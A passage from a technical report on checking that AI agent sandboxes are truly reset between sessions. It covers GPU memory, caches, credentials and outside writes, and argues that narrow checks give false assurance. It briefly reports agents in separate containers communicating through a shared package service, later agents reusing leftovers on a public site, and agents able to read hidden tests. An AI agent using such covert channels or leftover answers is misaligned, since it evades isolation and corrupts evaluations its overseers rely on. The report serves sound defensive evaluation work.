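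Their own protocols account for a distant helper, but with a weaker guarantee. The verifier asks a series of questions and times each answer, so a reply from farther away would arrive too late. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) gives an example with 8 KB of memory and 71 timed questions. If a cheating device may pass at most once in 1,000 attempts, the protocol guarantees erasure of only 90% of the memory. The remaining 0.8 KB could hold a note of about 800 characters.

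Gil-Pons and colleagues also point out that the 2010 security proof is informal. They ran seven protocols on real devices and found them feasible, although slow devices needed several seconds. The largest device had 440 KB of memory, and an 80 GB GPU has about 180,000 times as much.

Timing might also reveal whether the random data is on the GPU. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that distinguishes a GPU's own memory from slower memory elsewhere. If the GPU reads its own memory at 2,000 GB per second and the host's at 25 GB per second, reading 80 GB takes 0.04 seconds from the GPU and 3.2 seconds from the host, an easy difference to detect. But a GPU that kept 1 MB of old data would have to fetch only 1 MB of the random data from the host, which adds 0.04 milliseconds. The test could therefore show that the random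 data filled most of the memory, but it would probably miss a small amount of old data. Monfared and colleagues present their measurements as heuristic indicators, not proofs. They also warn that a host with enough privileges can reset or forge the GPU's usage counters, so the counters can't replace the timing test.

Most operators don't need a proof of this kind because they control the host and the agent runs inside a virtual machine. They can overwrite the GPU's memory from the host, then read it back and search for markers. The driver reserves some memory that ordinary programs can't reach, so switching the server off completely is more thorough, though it takes longer. Neither method changes the GPU's firmware. An erasure proof is worthwhile when the operator suspects that the device's software misreports what it has erased.

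### Volumes, caches and databases

For storage and services that the operator runs, the most direct check is an inventory from the service's side. A search from inside the agent's environment can find only what the agent's own account may see. The operator should instead use an administrator account that no agent has ever had access to:

1. Before the session, list everything in the service, including accounts, access tokens, scheduled jobs and settings. Record a hash for each stored item.
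2. Run the session with a credential that no other session uses.
3. After the reset, wait for late writes to finish and make the list again.
4. Compare the lists, and use the service's log to find out which credential made each change.

The separate credential matters because other machines use the same service. In the invented example below, the inventory alone would show that someone added three packages but not who did it.

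| Item in the package cache | Before | After | What the operator finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of packages | 1,204 | 1,207 | The session requested two of the new packages, and another machine requested one |
| Hash of an existing package | 7be1 | c04d | The contents changed but the version number didn't, so later sessions may install altered software |
| Accounts | 3 | 3 | No change in number, but the names and permissions also have to match |
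| Access tokens | 5 | 6 | The session created a token that may outlast its own credential |

A package service can hold accounts and repositories as well as packages. In 2026, OpenAI reported that agents in separate containers had communicated through a shared package service, where staff later found accounts and repositories that didn't belong there. Replacing every container would not have removed those accounts and repositories.

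A read-only credential prevents most such changes, and the operator can test it by checking that a write fails and a read succeeds. Even then, the cache may store a new package when an agent requests one that isn't already there. To prevent this, the operator can fill the cache in advance and stop it from fetching anything else.

Build caches store the results of earlier compilation steps so that later builds can reuse them. If a session leaves a wrong result in the cache, the next agent's program can be faulty even if its source code is correct. To check the cache, the operator can build a test project with and without it and compare the results, provided the project builds reproducibly.

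A mounted volume is easiest to handle if every session gets a new one. Otherwise, the operator makes a manifest of it from the host. Network storage may keep earlier versions of changed or deleted files, so the manifest should include those versions too. They could help a later agent, as leftover git history did in Anthropic's tests.

A database check needs to cover user accounts and scheduled jobs as well as rows, because a session with sufficient permissions could have added either. Creating a new database from a saved copy removes most leftover changes, but accounts and jobs often belong to the server, not the individual database, and survive the replacement.

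If several sessions use the same model server, its caches need checking too. These servers often store the results of processing the start of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt starts the same way. Ibrahim and colleagues found that response times fully separated cached from uncached beginnings on all four models they tested, even over an internet connection with an average round trip of 78 milliseconds. An operator can therefore check the cache by sending a long random text before the reset and again afterwards, then comparing the second response time with that of a new random text. If the old text is consistently faster over several trials, the cache has survived. A later agent could learn little from this cache because it would have to guess the earlier text. The conversation histories that some of this software saves in plain text on disk are a bigger concern, and a manifest of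 the server's disk would reveal them.

### Namespaces and revoked credentials

In Casheekar and Tangirala's replay experiment, giving each session its own namespace, such as a separate folder or database, stopped state from carrying over. With a real agent, the service itself has to enforce this separation.

*DreamBench-SWE* is a benchmark of how coding agents use memories from earlier sessions. In the conditions that used an outside memory service, Singh gave each sequence of sessions a separate user ID, and the connecting software searched only for memories with that ID. This prevents accidental mixing of memories between sequences as long as every request goes through that software. It wouldn't stop an agent with the service's access key from using a different ID.

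To test the boundary, the operator puts a marker in session A's namespace and tries to read it with session B's credential. The service should deny the read. The same credential should still be able to read a marker in session B's own namespace. Otherwise, the denial might only mean that the credential doesn't work.

Revoking a credential also needs a test, because the request to revoke it usually returns only the kind of success message that Hao and colleagues distrust. The operator can proceed as follows:

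1. Use the session's credential for a harmless request and confirm that it works.
2. Revoke it at the service that accepts it.
3. Repeat the same request and confirm that the service rejects the credential. A timeout doesn't count, since the service may simply be unavailable.
4. Make the request with a different, valid credential to confirm that the service is running.
5. List all remaining credentials and revoke any that the session created.

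Some services issue signed tokens and check only the signature and expiry time, so a token can still work after the operator has revoked the account behind it. If a token lasts an hour and the next session starts two minutes after the operator revokes the account, the token could work for up to 58 minutes of that session. The operator can wait for the token to expire or use shorter-lived tokens. Some services also cache the result of a credential check for a few minutes, so it is sensible to repeat step 3 just before the next session.

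### Public sites and outside accounts

An operator can't make a complete inventory of a site that somebody else runs. The best substitute is a log of everything the session sent out, made by a proxy that all its traffic must pass through and stored where the agent can't edit it. The log should record the session, time, address and type of each request.

Web requests that create or change something usually use POST, PUT, PATCH or DELETE, so they are easy to pick out. Filtering by method will miss some changes, because some sites also change data in response to an ordinary page request. The proxy also has to decrypt the traffic, which requires installing the operator's certificate in the golden image. Without decryption, it can record only which sites the agent contacted and how much data the agent sent.

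Each write is then an open item until someone deals with it. The operator checks whether the post, file or account still exists, preferably without logging in, since a later agent may see the public version. If the operator can't remove it, they can ask the site to remove it and block the address in the meantime. Search engines and archives may have made copies.

In July 2026, unusual outbound traffic led AISI to discover the leftovers that later agents had reused on a public site. AISI worked with the site's owner to remove them, which resetting its own machines could not have done.

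Preventing outside writes is much easier than tracking them down. The coding agent in the example can reach only the package cache, so its operator only needs to verify that the network block works. They can try to contact their own test site from inside the environment, then check the site's log as well as the error message, because a request can arrive even if the reply doesn't.

### How DreamBench-SWE limited its claim

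Singh had to discard the first *DreamBench-SWE* results as evidence because an audit found that agents could read files outside their task folder, including the hidden tests and reference solutions. Singh then moved the agents and the language model that judged their memories into containers without those files.

Three tests then checked the new boundary, and all passed. The host's user folders, the benchmark's code and the hidden files weren't visible from inside the agent's container. Neither the agent nor the judge could read a marker planted outside its container, although both could still do their work. Checking that they could still work was important because an agent in a broken container couldn't read the marker either.

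Singh describes the run as "container-filesystem isolated from scored benchmark artifacts and not network-isolated". The containers needed a network connection to reach the hosted model, so they could in principle reach other outside services too. An operator who reads this description knows that Singh tested the filesystem boundary and that the network boundary still needs a check.

Singh reports that an automatic scanner for contamination flagged some results, but inspection traced the flags to text that the agents were supposed to see. The paper therefore found no evidence that agents read the hidden files.

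The hidden files are still on the host, and Singh acknowledges that mounting an extra folder for debugging could expose them again. The published records list the folders and network policy used in the reported run. If the container isn't available, the software records a failure and doesn't start the agent without it.

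## Why checking only what the reset controls gives false assurance

A system disk that matches its manifest is evidence only about the disk, not about GPU memory, caches or outside accounts. In the same way, any check limited to what the reset controls can't show whether anything outside it was reset. Because checking the other layers takes extra work, an operator may be tempted to skip them and treat the environment as fully reset once the disk matches.

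### The argument step by step

With *A* for what the agent can change, *R* for what the reset restores and *C* for what the check inspects, the argument runs as follows:

1. A reset can have an execution failure, inside *R*, or a scope failure, outside it.
2. A check can find a leftover only in a component that it inspects, which means only in *C*.
3. If *C* lies within *R*, the check never inspects the components where scope failures happen. If the two kinds of failure are independent, it is as likely to pass after a scope failure as without one.
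4. A result that is equally likely either way is no evidence either way, so a pass leaves the probability of a scope failure where it was.

Step 4 applies a general rule about evidence. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto on how to argue that a system is safe, states that evidence must support a claim and also distinguish it from its negation.

Step 3 has an exception. Suppose an earlier session altered a package in the shared cache, and a setup script installs that package after the reset. The altered files are now on the system disk, where a manifest comparison would find them even though the cache lies outside *R*. Operators can therefore catch some leftovers by comparing files after the setup scripts run, but only those that the scripts copy.

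### Working through the numbers

As an invented example, suppose 5% of resets have an execution failure and 10% have a scope failure, independently. The operator's narrow check, with *C* inside *R*, catches 99% of execution failures. A broader check, such as searching the volume and the cache for markers, catches 60% of scope failures. Neither check gives false alarms.

| | All resets | Resets that pass the narrow check | Resets that pass both checks |
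|---|---|---|---|
| Full reset | 85,500 | 85,500 | 85,500 |
| Execution failure only | 4,500 | 45 | 45 |
| Scope failure only | 9,500 | 9,500 | 3,800 |
| Both failures | 500 | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 100,000 | 95,050 | 89,347 |
| Share that are full resets | 85.5% | 90.0% | 95.7% |

A pass on the narrow check raises the chance of a full reset from 85.5% to about 90%, entirely by removing execution failures. Scope failures still make up 10% of the passes (9,505 of 95,050).

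Even a perfect narrow check would pass 95,000 resets, of which only 85,500, or 90%, were full. Raising the check's detection rate from 99% to 99.9% would increase the share of full resets among passes by less than 0.05 percentage points. Adding the broader check raises that share to about 96%, even though the broader check misses 40% of what it looks for.

So far the 10% has meant that one session in ten changes something outside *R*. It could instead be the operator's estimate of the chance that the reset's design has a gap. A gap would then affect every session that uses the layer the design missed, and the estimate would still be 10% after a thousand passes on the narrow check.

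The two kinds of failure may be correlated, because a team that writes careless scripts may also overlook a volume. Suppose half of all teams are careless, with execution failures in 9% of resets and scope failures in 18%, while the other half are careful, with 1% and 2%. The averages are still 5% and 10%. One pass now lowers the probability of a scope failure from 10% to 9.7%, because it slightly raises the probability that the team is careful. Twenty passes in a row lower it to 4.5%. This reduction depends entirely on how strongly care with scripts correlates with care about scope, and searching the volume would be a more direct check.

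A related problem is that when a claim requires all its parts to be true, confidence in it can't exceed confidence in the least certain part. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a section of an argument that an AI system is safe. The section has seven independent components, and 95% confidence overall requires 99.3% confidence in each (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). The claim that seven layers are all clean has the same form. If an operator is 99.3% sure of six layers but only 80% sure of the package cache, overall confidence is 77%. Becoming certain about the other six would raise it only to 80%.

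### How the check comes to share the reset's gaps

When a check covers only what the reset controls, it is usually because both use the same list, tool, team or credentials, not because an operator decided to leave a layer unchecked. In the simplest case, a script restores a list of folders and the check then reads the same list.

*Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (Rovai, 2026) describes this mistake in a comparison of two public catalogues of objects in Earth orbit. A safeguard calculated seven counts twice, once directly from the source files and once from a database built from them, and raised an error if any pair differed. All seven pairs agreed, but three of the counts were wrong. One was the number of objects that one catalogue listed as still in orbit and the other did not. Both methods gave 932, but the correct figure was 220.

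Both methods had imported the same list of status codes for objects that were gone. They treated every other code as "still in orbit", including the codes for objects that had exploded or docked with another spacecraft. When Rovai counted only objects whose codes clearly meant either "gone" or "still in orbit", the result was 208, all of which later checks confirmed.

A reset check makes the same mistake if it treats everything missing from its list as clean. A safer check sorts every mounted volume, device and credential into "restored", "deliberately kept" or "unclassified", and fails if anything is unclassified. Such a test immediately found nine unclassified codes in Rovai's original program. It did not detect that the first correction put two codes in the wrong category, so someone still has to justify each entry.

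Another of Rovai's checks counted the same database entries again, so its 3,564 results, exactly the sum of six of the seven counts, were not independent confirmation. Similarly, an operator can pass three checks, using a disk manifest, an image digest and a list of changes in the container's writable layer, without any of them covering a mounted volume.

Asking an AI model to write the second check may not help either. Rovai asked three models for an independent way to calculate the faulty count, and 72 of the 75 programs they wrote reproduced the error. Even when the prompt included the catalogue's definitions of the codes, 29 of 30 programs repeated it. The study covers one program and one family of errors, so it doesn't show how common such failures are elsewhere. But it suggests that an operator should give the model the sandbox's configuration and keep the reset script out of the prompt.

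Using the same tool to reset an environment and to check the reset also gives false assurance. HashiCorp's Terraform creates cloud machines from a written description and can later compare them with it. An older HashiCorp guide, *Detecting and Managing Drift with Terraform*, describes how the program detects a changed label or a deleted machine and can correct either one if the user approves. But Terraform can't detect changes to anything it doesn't manage, such as software installed inside a virtual machine.

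Terraform can also be set to ignore a field, which narrows the comparison further. In the guide's example, the description specifies a new machine image but sets Terraform to ignore that field. Terraform then reports "No changes. Infrastructure is up-to-date", although the machine still has the old image. If an operator replaced the golden image while that setting was in place, sessions could keep running from the old one.

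A more everyday example is Git's `clean` command, which deletes untracked files. According to the Git manual, it leaves ignored files in place unless the user adds the `-x` option. Projects commonly set Git to ignore build products and caches, so if an agent saves its answers in an ignored build folder, the default clean-up keeps them. The obvious follow-up check, `git status`, applies the same ignore rules and reports that the working folder is clean. Docker's `diff` command has a similar gap because it doesn't check volumes.

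When the same people write the reset and the check, they can also make the same mistake in both. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reviews research on having several programmers write the same program separately, in the hope that their versions will fail on different inputs. In one experiment, the versions failed together significantly more often than if their failures had been independent. Programmers who share a training background, a programming language or reference material tend to misread a specification in the same way. Gaps in the specification are another important cause of shared failures, and for a reset, the equivalent gap is a layer of the environment that nobody wrote down.

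*The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) compares adding a second argument to a safety claim with adding a second version of a program. The comparison suggests that a second check adds less than it seems to if both checks start from the same list. The second check can still be worth having, since the paper also cites evidence that several versions can improve reliability without being fully independent.

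A reset and a check that use the same credentials can miss the same leftovers. Suppose the reset script uses a database account that can't see other users' scheduled jobs. The script won't delete those jobs, and a check with the same account won't list them, so the check will return the same result as if the database had no jobs.

### When isolation makes a narrow check sufficient

If isolation guarantees that the agent can't change anything outside *R*, scope failures can't happen and a narrow check is enough. Some environments come close. In MobileGym's simulated phone, for example, a single layer holds all the app data and settings that an agent can change. But the operator needs evidence that the isolation holds. If they are 98% sure that it does, even a perfect narrow check can't guarantee more than 98% confidence in a full reset.

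AWS has unusually strong evidence for one guarantee of this kind. On its machines with Graviton5 processors, a small part of the hypervisor called the Nitro Isolation Engine controls all access to each virtual machine's memory, processor state and devices. In *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, Saidi explains that AWS has proved mathematically that no unauthorised party can read or change a virtual machine's private data. Chong, Dockins and colleagues, who worked on the proof, report that the models and proofs total about 330,000 lines, all checked by computer.

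The proof assumes that the hardware and the compiler work correctly, and it doesn't yet cover the whole engine. It covers the core operations that start, run and shut down a virtual machine, but Chong and colleagues list PCI device management among the parts still to come. GPUs usually connect as PCI devices, so an operator can't yet rely on the proof for a GPU.

A bigger limitation for a reset is that the proof covers only the separation between virtual machines, not what a machine sends over connections it is allowed to use. The coding agent in the Linux virtual machine could add a package to the shared cache without breaching the isolation, because the operator gave it access to the cache. Starting the next session with the old disk overlay wouldn't breach the isolation either.

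### Listing the agent's routes

An operator can check more than the reset controls without listing everything outside it, which nobody could do. Apart from flaws in the isolation, an agent can change something outside its machine only through a connection that someone has provided, such as a mounted folder, a device, a network address or a credential. The sandbox's configuration records most of these connections. It is a better starting point than the reset script because it describes what the agent can change rather than what the reset controls.

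People who secure software builds already work this way. A build server runs code from many projects, and one build must not influence the next. SLSA's *Verifying build platforms*, part of a specification for protecting software from tampering, divides a build platform into five parts and suggests questions about each. The last column applies these questions to the coding agent.

| Part of the build system | What to ask | Where to look for the coding agent |
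|---|---|---|
| External parameters | Which inputs can users supply, and how does the system process them? | The task text and setup options |
| Control plane, which starts and cleans up builds | How does it share data with the build environments? | The scheduler's mounted folders, transcripts and saved notes |
| Build environment | What stops a build from persisting and influencing later ones? Which network services can it reach? | The virtual machine, its boot settings and the GPU |
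| Caches | How do they get their contents, and how does the system check these before use? | The shared package cache |
| Output storage | What stops a build from reading or overwriting another's files? | The mounted volume |

The answers still need evidence. SLSA lets organisations publish their own answers or seek certification from an outside auditor, who is less likely to share the reset team's assumptions.

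Casheekar and Tangirala list similar routes for agents, including callbacks, queues, public files and retained memory. They accept that nobody can trace every consequence on the open internet, so an evaluator should state the scope of the claim and account for each relevant route within it. If a route is blocked, the evaluator also has to verify that the block works.

A list of routes soon becomes outdated. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recommends checking every route the agent can observe or influence, and repeating the check after any change to the tasks, agents, evaluator or surrounding software. For example, a new tool that lets agents send messages adds a route even if the golden image stays the same.

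If the operator finds a gap, the scores from earlier sessions aren't necessarily wrong. Shao and colleagues distinguish a set-up that exposes useful information, an agent that uses it, and a score that rises as a result. An agent that never opened a leftover file may still have a valid score. If the agent did use the file, the operator can rerun the task without it and measure how much the score changes.

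Some routes will be missing from any list. A behavioural comparison like the one in *SWE-Residual* doesn't require a list and can reveal the effects of missing routes, but it takes so many runs that it makes sense to list the routes first.

### If execution failures are more common

Broader checks are less valuable if scope failures are rare. The table repeats the earlier calculation and adds a case with the same detection rates, in which 10% of resets have an execution failure and only 1% have a scope failure.

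| Checks passed | 5% execution, 10% scope | 10% execution, 1% scope |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.5% | 89.1% |
| Narrow only | 90.0% | 98.9% |
| Broader only | 91.0% | 89.6% |
| Both | 95.7% | 99.5% |

In the new case, the narrow check catches almost all the leftovers. Published incidents are a poor guide to which case is more realistic. The Cloudborne experiment and the 2026 incidents all involved leftovers in places that the reset covered only partly or not at all, but a surprising gap is more likely to reach the news than a crashed script that someone fixed the same day.

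Narrow checks also use few enough resources to run after every reset. In *AlphaDiana*, Zhou and colleagues describe a strict mode that stops the run if a sandbox fails to set up, which prevents sessions from starting in a half-built environment. But a successful reset can mean different things in their system, because developers can implement the reset function to restore a whole disk snapshot, clear some temporary folders, restart services or recreate only the task's own state. The operator has to know which of these happened before deciding what else to check.

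It makes sense to run the narrow check every time and the broader one less often. Gaps in scope usually come from the design, so looking for them matters most before the first session and after any change to the agent's access. Shared services need a check every time a session writes to them.

### Discarding the machine

Deleting the whole machine after each session widens *R* to include everything stored only in the machine. It also makes execution failures easier to detect, because the operator mainly has to confirm that the old machine and its disks are gone. But operators who feel that this leaves nothing to check may miss the agent's changes to a separate volume, a cache or an outside account, which were never stored in the machine.

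At the highest of its three build levels, the current SLSA specification requires the platform to create a new environment for each build, so that no build can affect the environment of a later one. A separate rule forbids builds from putting false entries into a cache that other builds use, and requires the output to be identical with and without the cache. This second rule is needed because a shared cache can carry data from one build to another even when each build runs in a new environment.

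Even then, the specification allows a build to call a remote service outside the platform's boundary. A service that keeps data between calls could connect two builds even if the platform fully deletes their environments, much as a shared package service connected the agents in OpenAI's separate containers.

### What ten public protocols document

Casheekar and Tangirala reviewed ten agent-testing protocols and found that eight explicitly stated what they reset or kept, but only three gave explicit evidence for separate runs. They marked a point "explicit" if a public source, as available on 15 August 2026, stated the rule and the resources it covered, and "partial" if the scope or evidence was incomplete.

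| Protocol | Reset or deliberate retention | Evidence for separate runs | What the public sources leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Explicit | Explicit | |
| τ-bench | Explicit | Explicit | |
| AgentCanary | Explicit | Explicit | |
| WebArena | Explicit | Partial | State outside its own websites |
| OSWorld | Explicit | Partial | Services outside the virtual machine |
| Cybench | Explicit | Partial | State outside the container |
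| ToolSandbox | Explicit | Partial | Whether tools that call outside services can connect runs |
| WorkArena | Explicit | Partial | Whether anyone checks that the clean-up worked |
| TheAgentCompany | Partial | Partial | What the reset covers, and whether anyone checks it |
| RE-Bench | Partial | Partial | What the reset covers, and whether it succeeds |

Of the seven protocols with partial evidence for separate runs, six left some doubt about what the reset covered, and three about whether it had worked. Checking only what the reset controls can't resolve the doubt about coverage, which was the most common gap.

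An "explicit" mark doesn't mean anyone tested the separation. For SWE-bench, the mark is based on a statement that Docker isolates each task and on another review's report that state is cleared between runs. The case for τ-bench is stronger because its tools are ordinary Python functions that change a database, and the benchmark re-creates that database for each run. The agent has little opportunity to change anything else, so resetting only the database may well be enough.

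Because one reviewer assigned the marks from public sources alone, the table may miss careful checks that some teams run in private.

### What the Agentic Benchmark Checklist asks

Zhu and colleagues' advice to clear all old data and state before each new task is item T.4 of their Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a list of yes-or-no questions for people who build or use agent benchmarks. Nine of the ten benchmarks they checked passed this item. BIRD, which tests database queries, failed because it neither opened its database file as read-only nor restored it between runs, so one agent could have changed the data for the next.

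Most of the explanations for the nine passes name a reset method without reporting a test result. Four give the same explanation, that the benchmark uses Docker containers and clears the state between runs. OSWorld passed because it uses virtual machines, which the assessment says ensures that all leftover data is cleared. But OSWorld failed another item because its evaluator depends on live web pages. Changes to those websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in its browser section. Agents didn't cause these changes, but the example shows that restoring a virtual machine exactly doesn't restore everything that affects the score.

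KernelBench shows why a single yes-or-no answer can mislead. Zhu and colleagues cite its uncleared GPU memory in their main text as an example of leftover data. In their detailed assessment, however, KernelBench passes item T.4 because it evaluates programs in separate processes and clears the state between runs. The memory problem appears under T.5, which covers whether the benchmark isolates agents from the correct answers. Both descriptions can be right, because the answers came from a step within the same process, not an earlier run. An operator who checked only T.4 would miss the memory problem.

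Casheekar and Tangirala drew on these assessments, so the two reviews don't confirm each other independently. Five of their ten protocols also appear in the earlier review. For τ-bench and Cybench, they marked the reset "explicit" based only on what Zhu and colleagues wrote under item T.4.

Another item in the checklist comes closer to covering scope. It applies to benchmarks that score an agent by the state it leaves behind, and a benchmark passes if its evaluator checks irrelevant state as well as the state the task was supposed to change. Of the three benchmarks it applied to, only τ-bench passed; WebArena and OSWorld failed. In OSWorld, an agent could make additional harmful changes that the evaluator wouldn't detect. If the agent made such a change on a live website, restoring the virtual machine wouldn't undo it.
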